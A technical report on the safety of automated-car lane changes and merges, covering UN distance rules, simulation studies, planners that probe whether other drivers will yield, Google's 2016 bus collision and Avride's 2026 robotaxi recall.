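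The researchers also simulated an attentive driver in the car behind and classed each lane change as easy, medium or hard for that driver. They then checked how hard the real driver had braked, treating anything up to 0.5 m/s² as no real braking and anything above 3 m/s² as hard braking. Real drivers braked less often than the formula and the simulation suggested, because people tolerate a short gap for a while after another car moves in.

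Only one assisted lane change, by Car A, was hard on both measures. The people in both cars felt it was unsafe, and the researchers decided not to repeat it on a public road. One event is too few to estimate a rate. But because the systems behave so consistently, the researchers expect that Car A would do the same in similar traffic, and that some owners have already experienced it. The driver is supposed to step in, but may not after seeing the system work many times.

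The test probably made short gaps look more common than they are, since the researchers deliberately placed a car where it would be in the way. It may also have made them look less dangerous, because the driver behind knew what was about to happen.

### Human drivers and the effect on traffic

Human drivers often change lanes with less than the UN distance, which doesn't apply to them. In *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) checked 7,832 lane changes by human drivers on German highways against it. In 43 percent, the vehicle behind was too close when the car crossed the line. If German drivers crash as rarely as the estimate based on the Virginia commuters suggests, there is at most one police-reported crash for every few hundred thousand lane changes that would break the rule. Most of those lane changes are therefore harmless, so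 a count of violations would also be a poor measure of crashes, though better than a count of all lane changes.

Because people rely on these short gaps, a car that refuses them might hold up traffic. Germany raised a related objection during earlier talks on the rule. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it pointed out that the formula ignores how vehicles speed up and slow down, and so "requires gaps that under some traffic conditions don't usually occur". It wanted to let manufacturers use their own formula as long as they kept the safety principle. Regulation No. 157 now requires the system to account for the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking.

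The 2024 study tested the effect by simulating a congested 434-metre stretch of German highway. The simulated cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a version of MOBIL without politeness. The researchers raised the share of cars that also had to respect the UN distance from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran each case 30 times. Traffic improved even at 20 percent. Density fell and average speed rose sharply, apparently because fewer cut-ins set off waves of braking.

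The average number of lane changes was almost the same whether none or all of the cars kept the UN distance. Cars that kept it did not use the short gaps, but smoother traffic gave them more long ones. An evaluator could therefore learn almost nothing from lane-change frequency about whether the cars kept the UN distance.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. Drivers in the Intelligent Driver Model overreact when someone cuts in, so avoiding cut-ins helps them more than it would help real drivers. The simulation also included only discretionary lane changes, such as overtaking, where a car that can't find a long enough gap loses a little time. It left out merges from a ramp, where the car may have to stop at the end of the ramp if it can't find a gap.

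### Keeping a safe distance in both lanes

The UN formula covers only the vehicle behind in the target lane. Other clauses cover the vehicles ahead, but less precisely. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to avoid collisions and to restore its following distance at the next opportunity if something disrupts it. A stricter planner checks the vehicles ahead in both lanes before changing lanes.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes such a rule for trucks. It allows a lane change only if:

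- the gap to the vehicle ahead in the current lane stays safe until the truck has completely left that lane
- the gap to the vehicle ahead in the target lane is safe both when the truck enters and when it finishes
- the gap to the vehicle behind in the target lane is safe when the truck enters

The first condition covers the case where the vehicle ahead brakes while the ego vehicle is still partly behind it. The second prevents a move into a gap that leaves enough room behind the ego vehicle but too little in front. After such a move, the ego vehicle has to brake to restore its following distance, which uses up the one second it left for the car behind.

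Far fewer gaps qualify if a planner also requires the full following distance in front. Suppose a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour at 50 km/h. Their front bumpers are about 28 metres apart on average, which leaves 23 metres between 5-metre cars. The UN formula requires 14 metres behind the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle would fit with 4 metres to spare in front. Regulation No. 157 sets a following distance of about 21 metres at this speed. A planner that required this in front as well would need a gap of 40 metres, nearly twice the average. In dense traffic it could wait a long time for one, and at a merge it might never find one.

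Strict distance requirements in the old lane can also make the lane change riskier in the new one. The truck planner's safe distance has the same form as the Intelligent Driver Model's desired distance. In the truck example, if the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s² while it pulls out and takes 4 seconds to clear its old lane, the model's normal values would require it to start about 100 metres behind the truck. If it is closer, it can pass the test by holding its speed until it is out of the lane, but then it enters the left lane at 20 metres per second with a car approaching from behind at 30.

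*Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) also checks the vehicle ahead in the current lane and the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane, and it requires a longer gap when the vehicle behind is faster. But it offers a compromise by separating a hard minimum gap, which the car may never break, from a longer preferred gap, which it may give up for a penalty. A planner like this can accept a 30-metre gap when the car's exit is near and reject the same gap when the lane change is only for overtaking.

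## Merging into dense traffic when no gap is large enough

A planner with a hard minimum gap cannot merge when every gap in the target lane is shorter than that minimum. If it drops the minimum, it depends on another driver to make room. On 14 February 2016, a self-driving car that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, predicted that a bus would let it in, moved over, and hit the bus.

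A Lexus SUV from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was about to turn right off El Camino Real, where the right lane is wide enough for two lines of traffic. According to Waymo's own account, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), engineers had recently programmed the cars to keep to the kerb before a right turn so that others could pass on the left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way, so the car had to get back into the line of traffic beside it.

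Google's accident report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, reproduced in Crowe (2016), *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*, confirms the sequence. The car stopped for the sandbags, and after the light turned green and a few cars went past, it began to move back towards the centre of the lane. Its test driver saw the bus in the left mirror but believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the car hit the side of the bus at less than 2 mph, while the bus was moving at about 15 mph. According to Waymo's account, the software had also detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

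Pritchard (2016) reports in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that video from the bus showed little more than a car's length between it and the vehicle in front. None of the 16 people on board was hurt. According to the Associated Press (2016), the accident report doesn't address fault. The transit agency concluded that the bus driver was not responsible, while Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software so that it predicts buses and other large vehicles will yield less often.

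The car and the bus were in one wide lane, so this was not strictly a lane change, but the planner had the same problem to solve. The sensors had detected the bus, but the software and the test driver both wrongly predicted that it would brake. A minimum distance might not have helped either, because the UN formula is also based on the driver behind braking and requires only about 9 metres at these speeds.

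### Why waiting can fail

Bae, Saxena and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* that very dense traffic has no safe area to move into until another driver creates one. A planner that requires a safe area before changing lanes can therefore get stuck.

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 to 14 cars, each 4 metres long, sharing 150 metres of lane at about 5 metres per second. The average gap was therefore between 7 and 11 metres, and some gaps were under 2 metres. A merging car of the same length, leaving 5 metres behind it (the UN distance at equal speeds) and 2 metres in front, would need an 11-metre gap, which is more than one and a half times the average in the fullest lanes.

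Roboticists use the term "freezing robot problem" for a planner that stays still because it finds no safe way forward. Bouton and colleagues encountered this while training a planner by trial and error. When they started it in dense traffic, it learned to stay still on the ramp, so it avoided every collision but never merged. They had to train it in lighter traffic first.

### How the conflicts arise

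Suppose a lane is moving at 10 metres per second with 12 metres between cars. A 5-metre ego vehicle doing 8 metres per second pulls into the middle of a gap, leaving 3.5 metres in front of it and 3.5 behind. If nobody reacts, the new follower will hit it in 1.75 seconds. Drivers in the 100-Car Study took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average to reach the brake when another vehicle moved in. A follower who brakes after 1.1 seconds still has 1.3 metres and needs to slow at only about 1.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. After 1.7 seconds, only 10 centimetres are left and a collision is unavoidable.

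Two vehicles can also enter the same gap from opposite sides. If one is in the left lane and the other is in the right, with the middle lane empty between them, each driver can check the middle lane and find it clear. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 3.5 metres apart when both cross their lane lines. If each moves sideways at 1 metre per second, they touch 1.75 seconds later. Both drivers may notice and pull back, see the gap open again, and make the same move a second time. A planner can avoid this by waiting a few seconds before trying again, but two planners with identical software would need to wait for different lengths of time.

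An aborted lane change is a third source of conflict, because the car behind in the old lane may already have moved up into the space the ego vehicle left. The ego vehicle also has less road left before its exit or the end of the ramp, so its next attempt will be more hurried. Continuing the lane change can be worse, though. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* describes a simulated scene in which a rival planner, Diffusion Planner, continued a lane change while moving more slowly than the car coming up behind, and the two cars collided.

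A car that never finds a gap may stop at the end of the ramp. The driver behind is probably looking over a shoulder for a gap too, and at 15 metres per second travels about 22 metres during a 1.5-second look. Stopping also makes it harder for the car to merge, because it then needs a larger gap. Under the UN formula, a car joining a lane moving at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres behind it if it matches that speed, but 35 metres if it has only reached 2 metres per second.

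### How one driver's braking becomes a wave

When a driver slows down to make room, the driver behind must slow down too. In a simple model by Gordon Newell, each driver repeats the movements of the car in front, a fixed time later and a fixed distance further back. If the delay is 1.5 seconds and the distance is 7.5 metres, the slowdown travels backwards along the road at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), while every car in it moves forwards.

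In Newell's model the slowdown passes from car to car without growing. Real drivers react late and often brake a little harder than the driver ahead. Suppose a cut-in slows the new follower from 15 to 12 metres per second, and each driver behind slows to 1 metre per second less than the car ahead. The thirteenth car stops completely, 18 seconds after the first one slowed and about 90 metres further back. Its driver can't see the cause, and the wave passes on to the cars behind. If someone in the queue fails to stop in time, police will record a rear-end crash that involved no lane change.

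*Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) uses Newell's model to divide a merge into stages. The merging vehicle produces two shockwaves and stops affecting the traffic where they meet, which is further down the road when traffic is denser.

Merging slowly also wastes road space in front of the ego vehicle. A car that enters a lane moving at 20 m/s at only 10 m/s, then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², ends up 33 metres behind where it would have been at full speed. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, vehicles in that lane are 40 metres apart on average, so the extra gap takes up nearly one vehicle's place. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites research indicating that such gaps can set off stop-and-go traffic, and that weaving sections lose 3 to 20 percent of their capacity once congestion begins.

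### Planning as if other drivers won't react

The simplest planners predict where each vehicle will be from its present motion and look for a path that stays clear of all of them. Lu and colleagues use a similar planner, which grows a rectangle of free space around the car until it meets another vehicle or a limit on how the car can move, then plans inside it. In their equations, the space that other vehicles occupy doesn't depend on what the car does. The planner completed lane changes in an average of 2.84 seconds and 28.59 metres without a collision. But if every gap in the next lane is shorter than the car, no rectangle can reach into that lane.

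Bae and colleagues measured how much this assumption impairs merging. The ego vehicle had to leave a lane blocked by a stopped vehicle and enter one where the normal spacing was less than a car's length. It had 40 seconds to do this, and no usable gap would open by itself in that time. Every 0.4 seconds, the planner generated 32 random sequences of steering and acceleration for the next 2.8 seconds, discarded any that came too close to another vehicle, and carried out the first step of the best one. The penalty for being outside the target lane rose as the road ran out, and was ten times as large with 5 metres left as with 50.

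The researchers ran the same planner with three ways of predicting the other cars' motion: assuming constant speed, using a neural network that predicted how they would respond to the ego vehicle's moves, and using perfect knowledge of their responses. The simulated drivers were all cooperative, all aggressive or mixed, and the planner didn't know which. Each cell in the table is based on 100 runs.

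| | Constant speed | Neural network | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged within 40 s, cooperative drivers | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Merged within 40 s, mixed drivers | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Merged within 40 s, aggressive drivers | 48% | 81% | 89% |
| Average time to merge, aggressive drivers | 35.2 s | 29.3 s | 28.3 s |
| Average closest distance, cooperative drivers | 0.69 m | 0.49 m | 0.72 m |
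| Average closest distance, aggressive drivers | 0.35 m | 0.30 m | 0.55 m |

With cooperative drivers, the constant-speed planner did nearly as well as the others. Its predictions didn't include other drivers making room, but they did so anyway when it moved up to the lane line. With aggressive drivers, it failed about half the time.

A count of lane changes would make the planner that got stranded most often look safest.

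### Predicting how other drivers will respond

The neural network raised the success rate among aggressive drivers from 48 to 81 percent, far more than chance could explain. But with every kind of driver, the planner using it came closer to other vehicles on average than the constant-speed planner did. The network's predictions were off by 1.9 metres on average, a large error when the closest distances are under half a metre. Only perfect prediction, which no real planner has, improved both the success rate and the distance to other vehicles.

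None of the runs ended in a collision. After 300 runs without one, the neural-network planner's true collision rate could still be as high as 1 percent, about 10,000 times the rough human figure of one crash per million lane changes. The comparison is unfair to the planner because merging into a packed lane is harder than an average lane change, but 300 runs are too few to show that the planner is safe.

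The "aggressive" drivers were also less aggressive than the word suggests. They ignored a car waiting beside them, but if any part of it was in their path, they had to stop until it had moved in. In effect, a planner could always merge once the front of its car was over the line. Some real drivers would squeeze past instead, as the bus did.

Bouton and colleagues instead modelled each of the other drivers with a cooperation level between 0 and 1, which set how soon the ego vehicle had to be due at the merge point for the driver to yield. A driver 4 seconds from the merge point with a level of 1 yields if the ego vehicle will get there in less than 4 seconds. At a level of 0.5, the driver yields only if the ego vehicle will get there in less than 2 seconds, and at 0 the driver ignores it until it has passed the merge point.

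The planner can't measure how cooperative a driver is, so it infers this from the driver's movement. Every half second, it compares that movement with what it would expect from a yielding driver and an indifferent one, and updates the probability that the driver is cooperative. Suppose a yielding driver would slow to 4 metres per second, an indifferent one would stay at 5, and the planner repeatedly observes 4.2. If it assumes that speeds typically vary by 1 metre per second, the first observation raises the probability only from 50 to 57 percent. After five observations, or 2.5 seconds, it reaches 82 percent. Lane-change conflicts develop in about two seconds, so a planner should start watching early.

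Bouton and colleagues ran each planner through 1,000 merges with a limit of 50 seconds. One group of planners searched through possible futures before each move, with a fixed assumption about the other drivers:

- The planner that assumed everyone would yield was the fastest, but had many collisions.
- The planner that assumed nobody would yield was the slowest and ran out of time most often. It also collided in far more than 1 percent of runs.
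- A planner that knew each driver's true cooperation level had no collisions, but still ran out of time in a significant number of runs.

The second result is surprising, because assuming the worst about other drivers should be safe. Perhaps the planner found no good option and took a bad one, or drivers who unexpectedly slowed for it disrupted its plan. A wrong model of other drivers was dangerous whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

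The planners that learned by trial and error did better. The learned planner collided in 2 percent of runs without any information on cooperation and in about 0.6 percent with the inferred probabilities, the same as one that knew the true cooperation levels. All three ran out of time far less often than the searching planners and were nearly as fast as the one that assumed everyone would yield. But 0.6 percent is one collision in about 170 merges, and Bouton and colleagues say that such a planner would need a separate safety mechanism before use on a road.

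Newer planners show similar gains and similar shortcomings. *MPCFormer* (2025), which learns from data how drivers influence each other, reached an off-ramp in more than 90 percent of runs, while two rival planners averaged 71 and 39 percent. Its collision rate averaged 0.5 percent. In *CARGO* (2026), automated cars learn to merge cooperatively. In the densest traffic, the success rate rose from 18.67 percent for the best earlier method to 31 percent, and the crash rate fell by 56 percent. The cars still failed to merge in most runs, though many of those runs ended without a crash.

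### Probing

A planner can also test whether a driver will yield by edging over or speeding up slightly, watching how the other vehicle responds, and then either merging or backing off. Human drivers routinely do this.

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of merging at a ramp. The ego vehicle accelerates briefly to probe how the other driver will respond. The driver eases off, so the planner infers that this driver is cautious, and the ego vehicle merges in front without losing speed. Planners that didn't probe couldn't tell whether the driver was cautious and merged behind. Probing takes a lot of computing, but the planner used it for only 8.6 percent of the manoeuvre and a simpler method for the rest.

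The driver behind the gap may also refuse to make room. In a simulation from *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the ego vehicle accelerated about 2 seconds in, and half a second later the car behind the gap accelerated too, to keep it out. The planner revised its estimate of that driver and reconsidered who should go first. When every driver on the main road was aggressive, the ego vehicle kept slowing down until it could join.

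Another driver's response to a single probe can mislead a planner. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a merge in which the planner rated the other driver as more likely to be aggressive after the first probe, but as cooperative after further observations. Committing or giving up after the first reading would have been a mistake.

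*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) provides the strongest evidence because it used real vehicles, though only small-scale ones. The ego vehicle had about 15 metres to merge into a line of cars, only one of which, chosen at random, would yield. Planners that probed for the car that would yield merged more often than a planner that only reacted, which succeeded only if it was already beside that car. The probing planners also steered and accelerated more. Each method had only 12 trials, so a method that merged every time could be judged clearly better than another only if the other failed at least five times.

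Probing also protects against overconfident predictions. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested an on-ramp where the approaching driver would not cooperate. Two planners overestimated the chance that the driver would yield, and collided. The probing planner identified the driver's intentions and completed the merge.

This was also the mistake in Mountain View. The car was moving at 2 mph and could have stopped within about 10 centimetres. To stop gently, at 2 m/s², a bus travelling at 15 mph would have had to start braking at least 1.7 seconds before the point of contact. If the planner had used its first movement to test whether the bus would yield, a bus still doing 15 mph at that moment would have clearly shown that it was not yielding, and the car would have had plenty of time to stop.

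A probe is safe only if the ego vehicle can still withdraw when the other driver doesn't yield. This is easy at low speed, with the car still on its own side of the line. At 30 metres per second, with another car approaching 10 metres per second faster, the other driver may have to brake hard just to respond. Even a successful probe makes someone slow down, and in a full lane that can start the kind of wave described above.

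### When the automated car is the one being cut in on

An automated car also affects merges by how it treats drivers who want to move in front of it. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, a study from Delft University of Technology, simulated a two-lane highway with an on-ramp and a 300-metre acceleration lane. The automated cars stayed in their lanes and the human drivers merged around them. The researchers compared two kinds of automated car:

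- A reactive car ignored a merging vehicle until the vehicle's centre had crossed the lane line.
- A predictive car responded as soon as the vehicle began to move over, and could slow down earlier for one that it expected to enter from the ramp.

The researchers set the automated share of main-road traffic at 0, 10, 30, 50 or 90 percent and the flow from the ramp at 250 or 750 vehicles an hour, and ran each combination ten times for half an hour. With reactive cars, the risk to the merging vehicle peaked about halfway through the lane change, and more drivers merged late or aborted. With predictive cars, the risk stayed low throughout.

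The human and automated cars used different formulas for following the car ahead, which could have caused part of the difference. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one formula for every vehicle. They counted a conflict when two vehicles passed the same point less than half a second apart.

| Vehicles an hour from the ramp | Aborted lane changes: reactive | Aborted: predictive | Conflicts: reactive | Conflicts: predictive |
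|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23 | 0 | 62 | 4 |
| 750 | 149 | 0 | 411 | 6 |

At the higher rate, about 375 vehicles join in half an hour, so there were two aborted lane changes for every five joining vehicles. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues conclude that the harm from reactive cars becomes prominent above a share of 10 percent. They tested no shares between 10 and 30 percent, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

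In dense traffic, the predictive car was limited because it didn't yield early below 5 metres per second, a rule meant to keep it from ever stopping completely on the highway. With a 50 percent share of predictive cars and heavy ramp traffic, the main road became congested, and vehicles merged about as slowly around predictive cars as around reactive ones. The simulation also gave cars nearly perfect sensors, and its human drivers could calculate how an automated car would respond to them, which real drivers can't.

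A longer acceleration lane helped. With half the cars reactive, 500 metres instead of 300 cut the aborted lane changes from 30 to 10.

Automated cars on the main road can make room without changing lanes. *Z-Merge* (2025) compared several methods for ramp merging. One that only adjusted the gaps between vehicles, without lane changes, never had a collision rate above 0.11 percent. Another had a collision rate of 21.2 percent when 5 percent of cars were automated and 4.5 percent when 60 percent were. The paper's new method, which coordinates cars both at the merge and before it, came down to 2.7 percent. This supports changing lanes less, at least for cars already on the main road, since the vehicle on the ramp still has to merge.

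### Who gains when automated cars give way

Wang and colleagues studied how cooperative automated cars affect traffic across a whole weaving section, a bottleneck where an off-ramp closely follows an on-ramp. Drivers passing through in the lane nearest the ramps can stay there among the merging vehicles or move one lane over to avoid them. In the model, human drivers choose whichever is quicker for them, so too many move over and total delay is higher than necessary. A central controller tells the automated cars which lane to take to minimise total delay.

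In the main example, total delay did not change until about 60 percent of the cars were automated. It then fell, reaching its lowest value near 70 percent. Suppose that, without automated cars, 60 of every 100 drivers would stay in the lane and 40 would move over, while the ideal split is 70 to 30. If 30 automated cars stay, the next lane becomes a little more attractive, and human drivers move over until the split is 60 to 40 again. Human drivers offset the automated cars in this way until all 60 cars that stay are automated and all 40 that move over have human drivers. Additional automated cars that stay then move the split towards 70 to 30, which reduces the delay.

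This model concerns delay, not crashes, and its lane changes are discretionary. It suggests that if only a few cars change lanes less often, the total number of lane changes won't fall, because other drivers will make them instead. But it assumes that drivers know which lane is quicker and settle into a stable pattern, and Wang and colleagues say that it suits flowing traffic better than queues. When they mixed several kinds of driver and automated car, the improvement began later, when automated cars made up about 75 percent of traffic. They also cite simulations in which a share of only 5 to 10 percent raised average speeds and damped stop-and-go waves, so the plateau applies to this choice of lanes, not to everything an automated car can do.

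### Whether assertive planners exploit drivers who yield

In Wang and colleagues' model, selfish human drivers take advantage of considerate automated cars. Planners that look for a driver who will yield could instead take advantage of considerate humans. The planner that Bouton and colleagues trained learned to merge in front of cooperative drivers, and the 2025 game-theory planner chose gaps in front of the more conservative ones. Considerate drivers would then bear most of the burden, and they could learn to stop yielding if a large fleet drove this way. Google's change after the bus collision has a similar side effect, because a planner that expects large vehicles to yield less often will tend to push in front of small ones instead.

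Someone has to yield at every dense merge, whoever is driving, and the delay is usually small. Letting one car in delays the driver behind it by about two seconds, and each following car is delayed by the same amount until a longer gap absorbs it. A merging car that doesn't try to get others to make room also causes delay. Among aggressive drivers, Bae and colleagues' constant-speed planner took about six seconds longer to merge than the one that predicted other drivers' responses, and on a ramp, everyone queued behind it would have waited as well.

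There is also some evidence that automated cars disturb the traffic behind them less than human drivers do when changing lanes. Wen, Huang and colleagues compared 180 lane changes by Waymo cars with 178 by human drivers on city streets (*Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data*). The vehicles behind the Waymo cars varied their speed less, and the estimated crash risk was half as high. But these lane changes were discretionary, so they don't show how the same cars behave when they have to merge and no gap is large enough. Some drivers may also have hung back because Waymo cars are easy to recognise.

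The reply is convincing for a planner that requests a gap and abandons the merge if the other driver doesn't make room, but much less convincing for one that moves over and relies on the other driver to prevent a crash. Both planners can have the same success rate, but an evaluator can tell them apart by recording how hard the driver behind had to brake in each merge, and how often the ego vehicle withdrew when that driver didn't slow down.

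## The Avride recall: robotaxis that changed lanes into other vehicles

In August 2026, Avride recalled the driving software in 223 vehicles after its robotaxis steered into vehicles beside them on public roads in Texas.

Avride fits its automated driving system to Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric cars. According to Avride's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, the company has tested them in Austin since October 2024 and has run a service in a 9.2-square-mile area of Dallas since 3 December 2025. Some of the cars carry passengers who book through Uber. An operator sits in the driver's seat on every trip, because Avride has not designed the system to run without one.

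On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, citing 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's system was driving in all of them, with an operator supervising. One crash involved an alleged minor injury. Investigators watched video of each crash and wrote that the driving "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

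NHTSA did not define either term. As with Tesla's Mad Max profile, assertiveness could mean changing lanes for smaller advantages or accepting smaller gaps.

### The 16 crashes

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. Avride's reports on the 16 crashes include a short description of each, with most street names removed. The table groups the crashes by what happened.

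| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi was changing lanes and hit a vehicle in the next lane | 3 | 2, 7, 20 |
| The robotaxi ran into the vehicle ahead | 3 | 3, 4, 7 |
| The robotaxi hit a stationary object | 2 | 14, 17 |
| Another vehicle moved across from a neighbouring lane | 5 | 3, 5, 20, 24, 27 |
| Another vehicle pulled out of a side road or car park | 3 | 19, 22, 30 |

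A robotaxi that never changed lanes would have avoided at most three of the 16 crashes. In five others, a driver beside the robotaxi moved across its path while it was going straight. In *Report 31101-14653* (2026), for example, a car in the left lane made a last-second right turn across two lanes towards a parking garage and hit the robotaxi's front corner.

Avride wrote these descriptions, so they may favour its cars. NHTSA, which had the videos, counted failing to slow for vehicles entering the lane as one of the system's faults. It also left a January crash in Dallas off its list, presumably because the investigators saw little that the robotaxi could have done. In that crash, described in *Report 31101-13952* (2026), a car drove past a stop sign and hit the robotaxi's right-side doors, and someone went to hospital.

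According to *Report 31101-13612* (2026), the alleged injury came from a crash in which a robotaxi passing a parked pickup at 14 mph hit the pickup's open door, so it did not involve a lane change either. The other party's insurer notified Avride in January of an injury. Avride later changed the report back to property damage only, because it had received no documentation and the other side had stopped replying.

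### Three lane changes

In the Dallas truck collision in December 2025, the robotaxi began to move from the left lane into the right lane, where a heavy truck was driving straight ahead. The robotaxi's front right corner hit the truck's rear left side. *Report 31101-13624* (2026) gives the robotaxi's speed as 7 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 1.2 metres. Only the robotaxi was damaged. The report does not include the reason for the lane change.

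The reason is clearer in another December crash, described in *Report 31101-13616* (2026). A pickup was parked in the robotaxi's lane, and a van was travelling in the lane to the left. The robotaxi began to move left at 20 mph, and its left side hit the van's right side. The robotaxi had to leave its blocked lane eventually, but it could have let the van pass first. With firm braking, it could have stopped from 20 mph in about 13 metres and 3 seconds.

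The third crash, described in *Report 31101-14150* (2026), happened in slow traffic in February 2026. As the robotaxi began to move left, a pickup in that lane drew alongside and was "mostly past" when the robotaxi's left front corner hit its right rear. The robotaxi was moving at 2 mph. The gap may have been open when the planner chose it but closed by the time the robotaxi moved.

In each of these cases, the robotaxi moved into a vehicle that was alongside it, unlike the truck example from the first section, in which a fast car approaches from well behind. A planner can reject a space that another vehicle is already using without a formula for closing speeds.

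The three crashes were also minor, and their reports list no investigating police agency. Similar collisions between human drivers would mostly be missing from the national figures in the section on crash records.

A rough calculation can help show whether the robotaxis changed lanes too often or judged the gaps badly, though three crashes are too few for a reliable rate and NHTSA's documents don't give Avride's mileage. If 200 robotaxis, NHTSA's estimate of the fleet in May, had each driven 100 miles a day from December to February and changed lanes as often as the filmed commuters in Virginia, they would have made about 650,000 lane changes. The highest estimate of human risk in the section on those commuters was one crash per 0.8 million lane changes, including unreported crashes. At that rate, the fleet would have had 0.8 lane-change crashes on average, with about a 5 percent chance of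 three or more.

To average three at the human level of risk, the robotaxis would have had to change lanes about 1.3 times a mile, nearly four times as often as the commuters. That isn't impossible in a city centre, but the fleet was probably smaller that winter and 100 miles a day is a generous guess, so the risk per lane change was probably higher than a human driver's.

The descriptions are better evidence than the arithmetic. If the robotaxi had waited for the van before pulling out, it would still have made one lane change. The same is true of the truck and the pickup. An evaluator who counted only lane changes would have scored the safe version and the crash the same.

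### The defect, and the operator's two seconds

Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes a software defect that could make the car veer, merge or otherwise move sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe margin from it. The defect includes abrupt swerves in response to a developing conflict, so a planner that skipped every discretionary lane change could still have it.

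Avride attributes the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints", under which the system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This leaves the cause unclear. The sensors may have missed the other vehicle, the car may have strayed from its planned path, or the software may have wrongly predicted what the other vehicle would do, as Google's did with the bus in 2016.

A planner can wait, probe, abort or alert the operator when it has low confidence that a gap is free, but it does none of these things when it has high confidence and is wrong. Raising a threshold like MOBIL's would not help much, and MOBIL's safety test would also fail if the planner had the wrong position or speed for the other vehicle.

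The operator was supposed to catch such errors. According to Avride, the car could move sideways with so little warning that the operator had no time to prevent a collision, even with the indicator on. An indicator shows that the car is about to move over, but not whether it has enough room. An unsafe lane change also starts the same way as the safe ones the operator has watched all day.

In the 100-Car Study, the vehicles were closest about two seconds after one began to move over, and drivers took more than half of that time to reach the brake. An Avride operator might therefore have prevented a crash by reacting as soon as the steering wheel turned, but probably not after waiting to see whether the system would correct itself.

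Operators can also react too late to a hazard straight ahead. In *Report 31101-13625* (2026), a tow truck stopped abruptly in front of a robotaxi in Austin just after a light turned green. The operator braked, but the robotaxi still hit the truck.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) uses NHTSA's crash reports for all companies. In 24 sideswipes and similar crashes between vehicles heading the same way, a safety driver had deliberately taken over shortly before impact, and the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of them. When the system was still driving at impact, the automated car struck the other vehicle in only 9 of 272 crashes. Safety drivers presumably take over mainly when the car is about to hit something, so this doesn't show that taking over causes crashes. But in those eight cases, taking over did not prevent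 the crash.

### What the updates changed

Avride says that three software releases between 5 January and 26 March 2026 fixed the defect. They made three kinds of change:

- limits on the car's sideways manoeuvres
- restrictions on the target lane
- a block on any lane change for which the system identifies a potential conflict

Avride gives no further detail. The limits on sideways manoeuvres probably cover how far or how sharply the car may move, which would address veering and abrupt steering. The target-lane restrictions could allow the car to enter only certain lanes, or only the lane it has planned to enter. The block resembles MOBIL's safety test or the UN distance rule, because it depends on how dangerous a particular lane change is.

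All three changes mainly target p, the risk per lane change, in the formula n × p + s. They probably also lower n, the number of lane changes, since the car gives up some of them altogether. But Avride did not limit how many lane changes the car may make, and it does not mention making the car overtake less readily.

The block works only when the system identifies the conflict. If the planner was confident because the system had missed the van or misjudged its position, a check that uses the same information would also allow the lane change. Avride may also have improved detection or prediction in these releases, but the recall report doesn't mention it.

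Avride's evidence that the updates worked is an internal review, in which it reassessed the incidents alongside near-miss records and data on disengagements, when automated driving ended and a person took over. The recall report gives no figures from the review. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, Avride said in response to the investigation that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. That decline could come from better lane changes, fewer collisions with parked vehicles, or easier routes.

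Two crashes from May 2026 show how the cars behaved after Avride finished installing the last of the three releases on 27 April. In *Report 31101-15099* (2026), a robotaxi pulled away from a traffic light in the centre lane, signalled and began to move left. The car behind it also moved left and tried to overtake. The robotaxi detected the car and braked, the car braked too, and a box truck hit the car from behind.

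In *Report 31101-15100* (2026), a robotaxi was merging from the right lane into the middle lane when a car began to enter it from the left lane without signalling, the kind of conflict described in the previous section. The robotaxi stopped to avoid the car, but a collision still occurred.

In both cases the robotaxi stopped when it detected another vehicle in the space, which the December robotaxis had not done. Stopping is better than colliding, but stopping partway through a lane change forces the drivers behind to react, and they may not have room to brake. In the box-truck crash the robotaxi touched no other vehicle, so a count of its own collisions would miss the event, and the police would probably record a rear-end crash between two other vehicles.

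The planner would have done better to wait until the driver behind was clearly yielding or overtaking before it started to move. It is hard to judge whether it could have predicted the overtaking, since the other driver chose to pass a car that was already signalling.

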